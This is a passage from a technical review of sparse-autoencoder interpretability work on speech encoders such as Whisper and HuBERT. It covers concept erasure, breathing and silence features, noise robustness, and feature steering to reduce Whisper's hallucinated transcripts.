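AudioSAE reports that erasing a concept takes the removal of only 19–27% of features, but this figure comes from an experiment on spoken vowels. Aparin and colleagues didn't test erasure on laughter, noise or any other non-speech sound. The abstract gives the figure in the same sentence as the claim that the features capture environmental noises, laughter and whispering, so readers will naturally conclude that removing about a fifth of the dictionary erases laughter.

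In the recordings, five speakers said the letters of the English alphabet. The team ranked the features by how well each one distinguished a chosen vowel, such as "A", from the others. They then deleted features in that order and retrained a vowel classifier after each deletion. After 1,152 deletions, or 19% of the dictionary, the classifier could barely recognise "A". It recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone.

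The deletions erase "A" at 19%, and the damage spreads to the other vowels at 27%. The gap between the two percentages is the evidence for disentanglement, because deletions in that range harm "A" and mostly spare the other vowels.

The number of deletions needed also depends heavily on the classifier. The main result used one without regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small. With a standard penalty, deleting 160 to 400 features (roughly 3–6%) was enough on HuBERT's last layer. Aparin's team prefers the main result's higher figure because a penalised classifier may ignore remaining traces of the vowel. But they admit that the unpenalised classifier was numerically unstable because it had more features than training recordings. Neither number seems reliable enough to apply to another sound.

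They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding features one by one. At layer 9, one or two features were enough to recognise a single vowel accurately. A concept can thus have a single feature that identifies it well, while hundreds of other features carry enough information to replace it. The same may be true of laughter. If so, laughter would still be detectable from the rest of the dictionary after its own feature was deleted.

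This weakens distributed coding as an explanation for the missing breathing feature. Vowels are about as distributed as anything in these dictionaries, yet a search for single features would still find them. To support the explanation, one would have to show that no feature carries much of the information about breathing, which is hard with this reference set because the speech samples contain unlabelled breaths.

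### Recognisers trained to write down breaths

Some teams train speech recognisers to tag vocal events, such as coughs and laughs, at the right place in the transcript. Their results are further evidence on whether breathing is unusually hard for a speech model.

*WESR* (2026), a project at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, defines 21 such tags. Fifteen mark separate events, such as a sigh between two words, and six mark a way of speaking, such as whispering or talking through laughter. The team fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 1,767 hours of tagged speech and tested it on 927 English and Chinese utterances that human annotators had tagged. A tag for a separate event counts as correct only if the model puts it in the right gap between words.

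Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, trained a smaller recogniser at Meta on 800 hours of carefully tagged English speech. They compared it with Whisper-D, a version of Whisper large-v2 that its developer fine-tuned on about 22 hours of tagged podcasts. Their scoring is more lenient because it counts the tags in each sentence and ignores their position. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

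| Sound | Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned (*WESR*) | Whisper-D | Recogniser from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 70.9 | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| Laugh | 43.7 | 67.3 | 83.4 |
| Sigh | 37.8 | 43.6 | 74.5 |
| Breathing | 0 | 11.0 | 72.9 |

Both versions of Whisper handle coughs well and breathing very badly. The poor performance on breathing seems to be due more to the training labels than to Whisper lacking a clear representation of breathing.

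In *WESR*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tags for 1,299 of the 1,767 training hours. On the human-tagged test, Gemini's F1 for the breathing tag was 2.9, so Whisper learned this tag mostly from labels that were probably wrong. Two much larger audio models, fine-tuned on the same data, also scored below 3 on this tag. The tag also overlaps with separate ones for inhaling, exhaling and panting. Merging all of these with sighs into one breathing category raised Whisper's score to 32.1, still the lowest of the seven merged categories and far below whispering at 73.6 and singing at 96.1.

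Whisper-D fails differently. Its breath tags were correct 82% of the time, but it detected only 6% of the 610 breaths in the test. A model that couldn't detect breathing would be unlikely to have such high precision. Whisper-D probably learned to tag only the most obvious breaths because the people who transcribed the podcasts did the same.

The 72.9 from Yang and colleagues shows that a recogniser can learn to tag breaths when it has enough good labels. Their model's word error rate also fell, from 2.39% to 1.62%. But the result doesn't show what Whisper's original encoder contains, because their model has a different design and was trained with an extra objective that taught its encoder to mark frames with any vocal event as "spoken noise". The other two systems use Whisper, but fine-tuning changed its weights. A direct test for the missing feature would be to train a classifier on Whisper's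 frozen encoder, using frames where annotators have marked every breath.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on one vocal sound helps a model recognise others. With 400 examples of crying and no other tags, their recogniser scored 32.1 on crying. Adding 25,000 examples of breaths raised this to 67.6, and adding both breaths and laughs raised it to 69.0. Crying, laughing and breathing all involve bursts of air from the lungs, so the model may be reusing what it learned about airflow. If Whisper's encoder does the same, it could have features for bursts of breath that respond to all three sounds, and a search for one feature per label would reject them.

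Yang's team recognises that the jump overstates the sharing. A model whose only tag is crying tends to use it for every vocal sound, and its precision in that setting was 20%. Adding tags for breaths and laughs fixes this whether or not the sounds share anything. Another of the team's experiments avoids much of the problem by first training the model to mark all vocal events with one generic tag, then fine-tuning it on the same 400 examples of crying alone. The score rose from 32.1 to 41.8, a gain of about 10 points, compared with more than 35 from the extra tags.

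## Features for silence, pauses and the start of speech

A speech recogniser has to represent pauses as well as breaths. Most silences look alike on a spectrogram, but they have different consequences for a model that transcribes words in order and timestamps them. Quiet before the first word means there is nothing to write yet. A gap between two words may need a comma, a full stop or no punctuation. The moment when speech starts or stops marks where a word begins or ends.

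Whisper's decoder can write timestamps along with the words. OpenAI's software uses them to decide where the next 30-second window starts, so a misplaced end timestamp can cut off a word. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper built for accurate word timings, locates each word in the recording by finding the encoder frames that get the most attention while the decoder writes that word.

Padding is a third kind of silence, and there is often more of it than of the other two. One recording in *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders* lasts 14.53 seconds, which fills about 727 of the encoder's 1,500 frames and leaves 773 for padding. Whisper does worse without this padding. Its architecture can accept inputs of any length, but *Moonshine* (2024) found that removing the padding gave worse transcripts, which Moonshine's developers took as a sign that OpenAI had trained on segments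 of exactly 30 seconds. *NPUsper* (2026), a project to run Whisper on phones, found that the model invented text more often for short unpadded clips, and that error rates fell as the input approached 30 seconds.

The boundary between speech and padding is also detectable in the encoder's output. *Simul-Whisper* (2024) transcribes speech as it arrives and uses a small unit to detect words cut off at the end of a chunk. This unit always fired on the last frame, where speech meets padding, so the developers discarded that frame.

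### Sadov's silence features

Sadov named seven silence and boundary features across three dictionaries. The table's last column, which is not Sadov's, gives a simpler cue that could have produced the same label.

| Dictionary | Feature | Sadov's label | Simpler cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 36618 | Silence before speech | Any silence |
| Whisper large-v3 | 87 | Start of speech after silence | A jump from quiet to loud |
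| Whisper large-v3 | 16226 | Noise at the start of a recording | Position in the window |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7744 | Gap between words where a comma would go | A long gap |
| Whisper large, trained on AudioSet | 6374 | Silence before a sound | Any silence |
| Whisper large, trained on AudioSet | 7186 | Pause after a repeated sound | A gap between loud stretches |
| Whisper tiny | 17 | Boundary between words, even without silence | A quick change in the spectrum |

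Most of these labels describe what comes before or after the silence. If they are right, low energy alone can't be what activates the features, since a quiet frame before a sentence and a quiet frame after it can have identical spectrogram columns. Whisper's two convolution layers give each frame access to only about 65 milliseconds of audio, so the encoder has to use attention to distinguish the two silences. Most attention heads in Whisper tiny needed only the nearest 0.2 seconds on either side, so recognizing that a silent frame comes a second before the first word would depend on the few heads that reach further.

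The encoder also adds a fixed pattern to each frame to mark its position in the window, so feature 16226 could be responding to the first few frames whatever they contain. Moving the noise to ten seconds into the recording would show whether it is.

A similar test for feature 36618 would replace the speech after the opening silence with more silence and measure the feature again on the same opening frames. The feature would barely change if it tracks low energy, but should fall if it depends on the coming speech. The window would need a loud sound somewhere else, because Whisper sets the spectrogram's floor relative to its loudest point. Sadov reported neither test.

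Nobody seems to have measured precision for a silence feature either, and doing so would require more specific labels. Suppose a recording has half a second of silence at each end and two seconds of pauses between words, or 150 silent frames in all. A feature active on exactly those frames has a precision of 17% if "silence before speech" means only the opening silence, which is 25 frames. Pauses between words also come before speech, and counting them raises the precision to 83%.

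Feature 17 was active at word boundaries, although fluent speakers usually leave no silence between words. Its dictionary had only 200 entries, and most of those that Sadov examined combined several similar speech sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests how an encoder could mark a boundary without a pause. In models trained without transcripts, single frames represented the current speech sound and its neighbours along separate directions, and boundaries between sounds emerged from this arrangement. Whisper may do something similar, though a boundary between sounds is not always a boundary between words.

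### Turning up the comma feature

Sadov manipulated only one of the seven features, 7744. Multiplying it by 100 on a recording of read speech produced a transcript with many more commas. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects the decoder's output.

Multiplying a feature by 100 does nothing on frames where its value is zero. If the software scales each frame's value separately, the feature was probably already weakly active in the unedited model during gaps where Whisper wrote no comma. It would then be a graded cue, strong where a comma is likely and weak elsewhere. Later layers could also have caused the extra commas by spreading a very large value to neighbouring frames.

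A hundredfold increase is far outside the feature's normal range. Sadov tried it on one recording and didn't count the commas or raise another feature by the same factor for comparison. Setting the feature to zero would be a more natural test. If the commas disappeared while the words stayed the same, that would show that Whisper normally relies on the feature.

Whisper would benefit from representing commas in its encoder. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR for Punctuation Prediction and Topic Modeling* (2023) notes that Whisper writes punctuation and words together. OpenAI also removed training transcripts that contained no commas. The decoder can predict many commas from the text alone, but a pause helps when the wording works with or without a comma.

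Speech encoders probably use more than the pause to detect a break between phrases. *Detection of Prosodic Boundaries in Speech Using Wav2Vec 2.0* (2022) lists the signals that earlier systems used to find these breaks, including pause length, syllable length, pitch and loudness. Speakers often stretch the last syllable before a comma and change pitch after it. Attention could combine these signals in the silent frames, which would then carry information about the words on either side.

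Models trained without transcripts also treat a pause differently depending on where it falls. *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models* (de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell pauses inserted between words from pauses inserted within words. All the models did better than chance, even on a language they hadn't been trained on, but models trained on the test language did much better. Telling the two apart therefore depends partly on knowing the language's words, not on loudness alone.

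### Finding boundaries by averaging spectrograms

Aparin and colleagues found features for the beginning and end of speech in layer 11 of HuBERT by a method that doesn't require listening to clips. They started from the features whose activation frequency on speech most exceeded that on music and other sounds. For each one, they took the recordings with the strongest activations, cut out a one-second spectrogram centred on the active frame, and averaged the cut-outs:

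A(b, t) = (1/N) Σ S_i(b, t_i + t)

Here *S_i* is the spectrogram of the *i*-th of *N* recordings, *b* is a frequency band, *t_i* is the time at which the feature was active, and *t* runs from half a second before that moment to half a second after. Averaging blurs the different words together and leaves only what the one-second cut-outs have in common. The energy should lie to the right of the centre for a feature that marks the start of speech, and to the left for one that marks the end.

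Two of the top five features matched these patterns: feature 3249 marked the beginning of speech and feature 3081 the end. Aparin and colleagues also plotted both features above a waveform, where they lined up with the start and end of the speech. They found similar features in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper but showed only the pair from layer 11.

The paper's main text calls these speech boundaries, while its appendix describes a search for the beginning and end of a word. The averages fit speech boundaries better. In fluent speech, the previous word would usually fill the left half of the picture, so a feature active at every word start would produce a much weaker shift to the right. But the average used only the strongest activations, so the features could also be weakly active at ordinary word boundaries.

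An average can also hide mistakes. For example, a feature might have 100 cut-outs, of which 60 show speech starting after silence and 40 come from the middle of a sentence. If speech has an energy of 1 and silence has an energy of 0, the average is 0.4 in the left half and 1 in the right half. The feature still looks like a speech-start detector, although 40% of its activations are wrong.

The team chose the top five speech-specific features as candidates, which makes it less likely that these features respond to any sudden onset. A feature that did should also be active on barks, slammed doors and drum beats, so it would be unlikely to rank in the top five. Reid's neuron 38 had no such check and might respond to any jump in loudness.

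*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) trained classifiers on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to find boundaries between speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recordings with hand-marked sounds. It scored them by F1, counting a predicted boundary as correct if it fell within one frame of a marked one and using each marked boundary only once. It left out the beginning and end of each utterance, which are the boundaries that features 3249 and 3081 seem to mark. Running the same test with those edges included, and scoring each feature alone, would give the missing precision figures.

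### Speaker information in silent frames

Silent frames can also hold information about the speaker. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) tested whether HuBERT's frames identify the speaker equally well throughout a recording. They divided each recording from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, into ten equal parts and trained a classifier with a learned weight for each part. The last part contributed most and also contained the most silence.

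Speaker accuracy was 30% to 50% lower on recordings with less than about 5% silence than on the rest. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because natural silences contain room tone and microphone noise that can help identify a recording, and because noisy recordings have few quiet stretches and may be harder to classify anyway.

In the better experiment, Feng and colleagues added a stretch of silence one-tenth as long as the recording, then trained a separate classifier on each part.

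| Silence added | Accuracy from the added silence | Best accuracy from a speech part | Accuracy from the speech part next to the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the front | 49.9% | 41.6% | 33.7% |
| At the end | 53.6% | 43.3% | 35.4% |
| None | – | 44.0% | – |

The added silence contains none of the speaker's voice, so its frames must have got the speaker information from the rest of the recording, most plausibly through attention. The neighbouring speech also became less informative about the speaker. The first part of the recording gave 41.8% without added silence and the last part gave 42.3%, and each fell by seven or eight points when silence was placed beside it. Feng and colleagues conclude that silent frames collect speaker information from the other frames.

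There may be a second reason for the high accuracy. A speech frame also represents a particular sound, which varies from moment to moment and makes the speaker harder to identify. A silent frame has no such sound, so the speaker would be easier to identify from it even if it contained no more information about the speaker than a speech frame. This wouldn't explain why accuracy fell on the neighbouring speech.

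The practical gain was small. With a classifier that used the whole recording, adding one-tenth silence at the front raised HuBERT base from 80.7% to 82.4% and wav2vec 2.0 from 73.9% to 74.8%. Doubling the silence removed the gain.

This result makes silence features harder to identify. A HuBERT dictionary feature that is active mostly during pauses could be tracking a voice, though a researcher who listened to its top clips would hear only silence.

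The closest evidence for Whisper comes from a medical study. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the frozen encoder of Whisper small to detect Parkinson's disease from recordings of people describing a picture. The classifier learned how much weight to give each frame and mostly favoured quiet ones, where patients' speech changed less from one moment to the next.

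However, Whisper's quiet frames weren't empty and could contain breaths or weak, breathy speech. Parkinson's disease may affect both, so the classifier may have used those sounds. Plantinga and colleagues show that the quiet frames are useful, but not that Whisper stores information from other frames in them.

### What Whisper's padded frames might contain

Padded frames would be a cleaner place to look for speaker information, because any they contain has to come from other frames through Whisper's unmasked attention. Nobody seems to have trained a classifier on the padded frames alone. Researchers usually discard them. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), for example, compares Whisper with recordings of brain activity and keeps only the first 110 frames for a 2.2-second clip.

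Whisper could be using its padding to store information about the whole recording, as some image models do with patches of plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) studied image patches whose vectors had become unusually large. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), these patches tend to lie in regions with little new visual information, and hold information about the whole image at the expense of information about the patch itself. Adding a few empty inputs, called registers, gave the model somewhere else to store this information, and the oversized patch vectors disappeared. If Whisper's padding serves the same purpose, that would fit its worse performance without padding, but so would the simpler explanation that Whisper was never trained on short inputs.

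Padding can change a speech encoder's output considerably without much effect on a task. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) tested this on WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, by padding recordings to four seconds and comparing the features with those from unpadded audio. With no mask to keep attention off the padding, the change at layer 4 was about 0.20 on the paper's scale for less than a second of padding and about 0.94 for more than three seconds. A fake-speech detector built on that layer had an error rate of 1.23% with padding and 1.48% without. Whisper's input often contains far more padding than the recordings in this test.

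## Sparse features when noise is mixed into speech

Most of the evidence on non-speech features comes from sounds played alone, such as a clip of laughter or a pause in a clean recording. In a café recording, the voice and the clatter share the same frames, so a dictionary that uses about 50 entries per frame has to divide those entries between the two. Aparin and colleagues trained the AudioSAE dictionaries mostly on audio without added noise. They mixed noise into clips with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 20 dB.

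### Detecting noise with a few features

Noisy speech was one of their four classification tasks, alongside gender, accent and emotion. The classifier had to tell it from clean speech, using 2,500 recordings of each from DEMAND. For each task, the team ranked the features by Fisher score, which compares the gap between two classes with the spread inside them. Its usual form for two classes is

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

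Here *m₁* and *m₀* are the feature's average strengths on noisy and clean speech, and *s₁* and *s₀* are the standard deviations. A feature that averages 2 on noisy speech and 0.5 on clean speech, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, scores 4.5.

Aparin's team tested how few features suffice by keeping the top *k*, setting the rest to zero, rebuilding the activations and training a linear classifier on them. They tested how many features carry the information by setting the top *k* to zero and keeping the rest.

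In the two-way tasks, gender and noise, 10 to 150 features captured most of the information. Removing the information completely took about 2,000 features, a rough figure for all four tasks. Because both figures cover more than one task, the exact numbers for noise may differ. Ranked features did better than randomly chosen ones in both tests. Activations rebuilt from the full dictionary worked as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so the dictionary lost little of the information these tasks needed.

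Clean speech is easy to tell from noisy speech, since the loudness of the pauses alone would often be enough. The dictionaries' training audio included DEMAND, so it is unclear how well the features would detect unfamiliar noise.

### Why thousands have to go

The two numbers are compatible if noise leaves a strong trace in a few features and a weak trace in many others. Suppose one feature separates noisy from clean speech by two standard deviations, and 1,000 others separate them by only a tenth of one. If all the features vary independently and follow bell curves, a classifier that combines them reaches these accuracies:

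| Features left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The strong one alone | 84% |
| The strong one and 1,000 weak ones | 97% |
| 1,000 weak ones | 94% |
| 100 weak ones | 69% |
| 10 weak ones | 56% |

Deleting the best feature lowers the score by only three points, because the classifier partly compensates by retraining on the weak ones. Real features overlap more than these do, so the weak ones would add less, but the pattern should be similar.

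Noise mixed into speech probably leaves weak traces in many features. It fills the pauses, so features for silence are active less often, and it covers quiet consonants such as "f", so features for those weaken too. Even if every feature for clatter were deleted, a classifier could detect café noise from the missing silence and consonants, because some of the evidence of noise is in the features for speech.

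### How much the classifier matters

The figure of 2,000 also depends on the classifier, which had no penalty on large weights. A classifier with more features than training examples can usually label every training example correctly, even if the labels are random. The vowel experiment had this problem, and adding a standard penalty sharply reduced the number of deletions.

The problem is less severe for noise because the team trained the final classifiers on rebuilt activations, which have only 768 numbers, rather than directly on 6,144 features with at most 5,000 clips. A second problem would remain even with more clips. If a flat boundary separates clean from noisy speech perfectly, doubling all the weights always improves the fit, so there is no best set of weights and the result depends on when the software stops. The team reported no penalised version of the noise test, but the vowel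 result suggests that one might give a much lower number than 2,000.

### Predicting speech quality from Whisper

Other studies train models directly on Whisper's activations, without a dictionary, and find that the activations contain a good deal of information about how degraded a recording is. *WhiSQA* (Close, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on a weighted average of the layers of Whisper small's frozen encoder to predict human listeners' ratings of the sound quality of speech. Across three test sets, the transformer's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the listeners' ratings, where 1 means that both put the recordings in the same order.

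Trained on the same 11,020 clips as an existing predictor called NISQA, the Whisper version averaged 0.89, compared with 0.82 for NISQA. The Whisper version had a much smaller lead over a predictor built on XLS-R, a self-supervised speech model. With the same training data, the Whisper version scored 0.91, 0.85 and 0.90 on the three test sets, and the XLS-R version scored 0.90, 0.83 and 0.89. XLS-R therefore also encodes information about quality.

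Quality covers more than background noise, because listeners also mark down dropouts and muffled sound. The predictor also has four transformer layers, so its score doesn't show that Whisper represents the information in a simple form. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) gives better evidence on this because it used linear probes, which it tested on recordings of English speakers. Using Whisper's representations, the probes explained 82% to 97% of the variance in three of four acoustic attributes, but did worse on the fourth than guessing the average. The four included loudness and reverberation time.

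Encoders also seem to represent how damage to the audio affects transcription. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026), small predictors used the frozen encoders of three audio language models to estimate how reliable a transcript would be, and they generally did better on deeper layers.

### Stable embeddings, silent features

Information that is easy to read from the whole activation can still disappear from a sparse code. The main evidence is the audit by Batra and colleagues, who also tested their seven encoders on audio with controlled corruptions. The embeddings of Whisper-S, presumably Whisper small, kept pointing in nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that its classifier relied on stopped firing, which produced the largest drop in score.

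These results come from the audit's abstract, which doesn't specify the size of the drop, the kinds of corruption, the layer or whether the corrupted clips contained speech. The team presented the work in July 2026 at *Learning to Listen* (2026), an audio workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The workshop accepted reviewed abstracts of up to four pages and doesn't archive them, so the result is preliminary.

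The missing layer matters because the choice of layer can change a score considerably. In *Listening at the Right Layer*, using an encoder's final layer lowered the score by at least 10 points in about half of the encoder-task combinations. *Which Layer to Trust?* (2026) compared layers of two other speech encoders for detecting fake singing, and found that the best layer, and how it shifted under corruption, depended on the encoder.

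The audit and AudioSAE used classifiers differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In AudioSAE, information about noise was so redundant that about 2,000 features had to be deleted to remove it. Aparin's team trained a new classifier after each change, so it could use backup features. Batra and colleagues describe features that an existing classifier needed and that became inactive in noise. A classifier fitted to clean audio can't switch to backup features, however many there are. The studies also used different tasks, with Aparin's team testing noise detection and Batra and colleagues testing the recognition of sounds despite noise.

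### Why a linear probe can work when the features don't

A small change in an activation can switch off a feature because a sparse autoencoder sets weak features to exactly zero. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a laughter feature scores 0.10, just above the 0.08 cut-off. Noise then turns the activation until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.98. That counts as very stable, but the activation has moved by about 0.2 at right angles to its old direction. If only 0.04 of this movement goes against the laughter direction, the score falls to about 0.06 and the feature is set to zero.

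A linear probe along the same direction still gives 0.06, which may be too weak to distinguish from chance variation on one frame. But if the readings on frames without laughter vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 independent frames has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so a steady 0.06 is easy to detect. Averaging doesn't help with the sparse feature, because it is zero on all 100 frames.

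Noise can also raise the cut-off for keeping an activation. In their stability test, Aparin and colleagues kept the 50 × *n* strongest activations in each clip of *n* frames. A burst of noise that strongly activates many features leaves room for fewer activations from the rest of the clip, so a weak speech feature can drop out even on frames that contain no noise.

A probe on the original activations can also use information that the sparse autoencoder's dictionary fails to reconstruct. Losing this information made little difference in AudioSAE's four tasks, and *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) found that sparse codes kept the information needed to tell singing techniques apart. The loss may be greater for speech mixed with noise if the dictionary has few features that represent such mixtures.

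One could test whether Whisper represents speech and noise separately by running speech alone, noise alone and the mixture through the encoder. If it does, the mixture should activate roughly the features of both. Missing features would suggest that features compete for a limited number of active slots, and new ones would suggest that the encoder represents noisy speech as something other than speech plus noise. Aparin and colleagues did not report this comparison.

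### Large changes that do little harm

Conversely, the embedding can move a lot while task performance barely drops. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, added non-speech sounds to speech at different levels and fed the mixtures to eight frozen encoders, including Whisper medium and large-v2. They measured how far the time-averaged embedding moved and how much worse classifiers and recognisers trained on clean audio performed.

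When a sound ran through the whole recording, sounds that moved the embedding further also harmed recognition more, with rank correlations averaging 0.81 to 0.88. That relation did not hold when Kovalev and Manocha placed the same sound either only over the speech or only in the pauses. At quiet to moderate levels, noise in the pauses usually moved the embedding more, but noise over the speech did more harm to the recognition of words, speakers and intentions. At 20 dB, sounds that were active most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when placed over speech and by 0.5 points when placed in pauses.

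The explanation they offer, which they have yet to test, is geometric. If a classifier scores an embedding *e* as w·e + b, a change from *e* to *e′* alters the score by

w·(e′ − e)

A large change at right angles to *w* alters nothing, while a small one along *w* can reverse the decision.

Noise in the pauses also affected the speech frames. Kovalev and Manocha averaged only the speech frames whose input contained no added sound, and this average still moved 0.28 times as far as the average of all frames. The effect shrank with distance from the noise and levelled off at about 0.2 seconds, the same range that Reid found sufficient for most attention heads in Whisper tiny. A feature on a clean speech frame may therefore change because of a noise just before it.

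Whisper was less sensitive to very quiet noise than the self-supervised encoders. Continuous sounds in the pauses that were 4 to 18 dB quieter than the recording's own background moved Whisper's embedding as much as a second take of the same sentence would. For the self-supervised encoders, sounds 24 to 34 dB below the background had the same effect.

### Eight features in CLAP

CLAP's training may explain why CLAP-HTSAT needed only about eight features per label in the audit, while the speech encoders spread the evidence across more features. CLAP is trained to place sounds and written descriptions in one shared space, so "dog barking" and "rain" have to end up in different places. Whisper is trained to transcribe speech, so separate features for these sounds don't improve its training objective if the transcript is already correct.

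The comparison may also reflect a difference in output format. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* describes CLAP as producing one vector per clip, whereas Whisper produces one for every 20 milliseconds. If Batra's team pooled features over the frames of a Whisper clip, the pooled set would include features from many moments and would look more spread out for that reason alone. The abstract doesn't describe the pooling.

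Spreading the evidence over more features evidently didn't protect Whisper-S, which had the largest drop. Losing one feature of 200 matters less than losing one of eight, but noise can weaken many features at once. If most of them were only just above the cut-off, they would become inactive together.

### Transcoders and "zero class-monosemantic routing"

The audit also looked at how information moves between layers, using transcoders. Their equations differ from a sparse autoencoder's only in the target, which is the next layer's activation:

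f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

L = ‖y − ŷ‖²

Here *x* is the activation at one layer and *y* is the activation at the next. Each entry of *f* detects a pattern in *x* and adds a direction to the prediction of *y*, so it describes one connection between the layers. *FTC*, a paper on models that combine images and text, reports that researchers have used sparse autoencoders and transcoders successfully on language models, particularly on the feed-forward part of a layer.

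Batra and colleagues' transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer's activations. A high figure is easy to reach because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so most of the next activation is carried over from the current one. If a layer's own contribution made up 1% of the variance, copying the input would already explain about 99%.

The audit found no route in Whisper-S that served only one class of sound. Laughter can still reach the later layers through several mixed routes together, much as several of Sadov's mixed features might combine to represent one laugh.

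The result is also compatible with the laughter features that Aparin and colleagues found in Whisper small. Their search accepted a feature even if half of its detections were wrong, and a route that inaccurate would hardly count as serving one class. The count of zero depends on how strict the definition was and how finely the test divided the sounds, and the abstract gives neither. For instance, if coughing and sneezing were separate classes, a route for both would fail, although a listener might consider it a sensible feature.

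## Changing the features that make Whisper transcribe noise

Researchers have to change a feature while Whisper runs to learn whether the model's output depends on it. For non-speech audio, they have mostly done this to reduce hallucinated transcripts, the fluent text Whisper produces when nobody is speaking.

### What Whisper writes over noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that non-speech sounds cause Whisper to invent certain phrases repeatedly. They collected these in a "bag of hallucinations", a list that software can use to delete the phrases from a finished transcript. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) merged their data with other public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Typical entries are "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued", which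 probably come from video captions. Deleting these phrases can also remove real speech, since people do sometimes say "thank you for watching".

Some of the text Whisper invents is harmful. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions included explicit harms, such as violent content. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

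### How the count depends on the rule

Published failure rates for the same model differ widely because researchers count different things. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud et al., 2025) counted any non-empty transcript of an UrbanSound8K clip as a failure, so Whisper large-v3 failed on 99.97% of the clips. Most of these failures were minor, since the whole transcript was "so" for 55.2% of the clips and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

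Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone. It produced output for all of them, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained a word. The rest contained only marks such as a full stop. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański's team got non-empty output from large-v3 on 40.3% of their clips. Barański's team used different sounds than Wang's team did, and different decoding settings might also contribute to the gap.

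The steering studies use neither kind of count. They rely on the two numbers in Whisper's own filter, the no-speech probability *p* (cut-off 0.6) and the text's average log-probability *l* (cut-off −1). In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues counted a non-speech clip as a false detection if

p < 0.5

In their June 2026 study of invented transcripts, Aparin and colleagues instead counted a clip as a failure whenever the filter would let it through:

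p < 0.6 or l > −1

Four invented clips show how these two rules, called the no-speech rule and the filter rule below, can disagree:

| No-speech probability | Average log-probability | No-speech rule (AudioSAE) | Filter rule (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.4 | Not a failure | Failure |
| 0.95 | −1.3 | Not a failure | Not a failure |
| 0.55 | −1.3 | Not a failure | Failure |
| 0.30 | −1.3 | Failure | Failure |

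In the top row, Whisper gives a 95% probability that the clip contains no speech, then writes text with high confidence. The filter keeps that text, so only the filter rule counts it.

This difference explains most of the gap between the two studies' baseline rates. Whisper small had a false detection rate of 37% in AudioSAE, averaged over three collections, and a failure rate of 72.63% in the June study. The collections differed, but both studies used the MUSAN noise clips, where the rates were 33% and 79.2%. So on roughly 46% of those clips, Whisper gave a no-speech probability of at least 0.5, but the filter would still have kept the output.

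Neither rule checks the text. A clip in the table's second row counts as a success even if Whisper wrote a complete sentence. OpenAI's software would drop that sentence, but companies often run Whisper on other software. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common choice, has none of these thresholds, so its users would see the sentence. The filter rule can also count a clip as a failure when Whisper wrote nothing. OpenAI's code includes the end-of-text token in the average, so if the decoder stopped at once with high confidence, *l* would be close to 0 and the clip would count as a failure.

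The two numbers are also poor detectors of hallucinations in at least one setting. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) describes a classifier trained on both and on the compression ratio, which flags repetitive text. Its F1 for detecting hallucinations was only 23.6%, because the values didn't separate invented text from the effects of poor audio. The two numbers may work better on clips with no speech, but a classifier trained with them as labels also learns their mistakes.

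### AudioSAE: shifting 100 features

In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues searched for features that go with false detections in Whisper small and then pushed them in the opposite direction. The method has four steps:

1. Run non-speech clips through Whisper and label each one by whether *p* is below 0.5.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict this label from the strengths of the 6,144 dictionary features. The classifier learns a weight β_j for each feature *j*.
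3. Choose the *k* features whose weights are largest in absolute value. Set s_j to −1 for those with a positive weight, to +1 for those with a negative weight, and to 0 for all other features.
4. While Whisper transcribes, encode each frame's activation with the dictionary, shift the chosen features, and pass the rebuilt activation on:

h′ = x̂(f(h) + α·s)

Here *f* is the dictionary's encoding step, x̂ is its decoding step and α sets the strength. With k = 100 and α = 1, each of the 100 features moves up or down by 1 on every frame.

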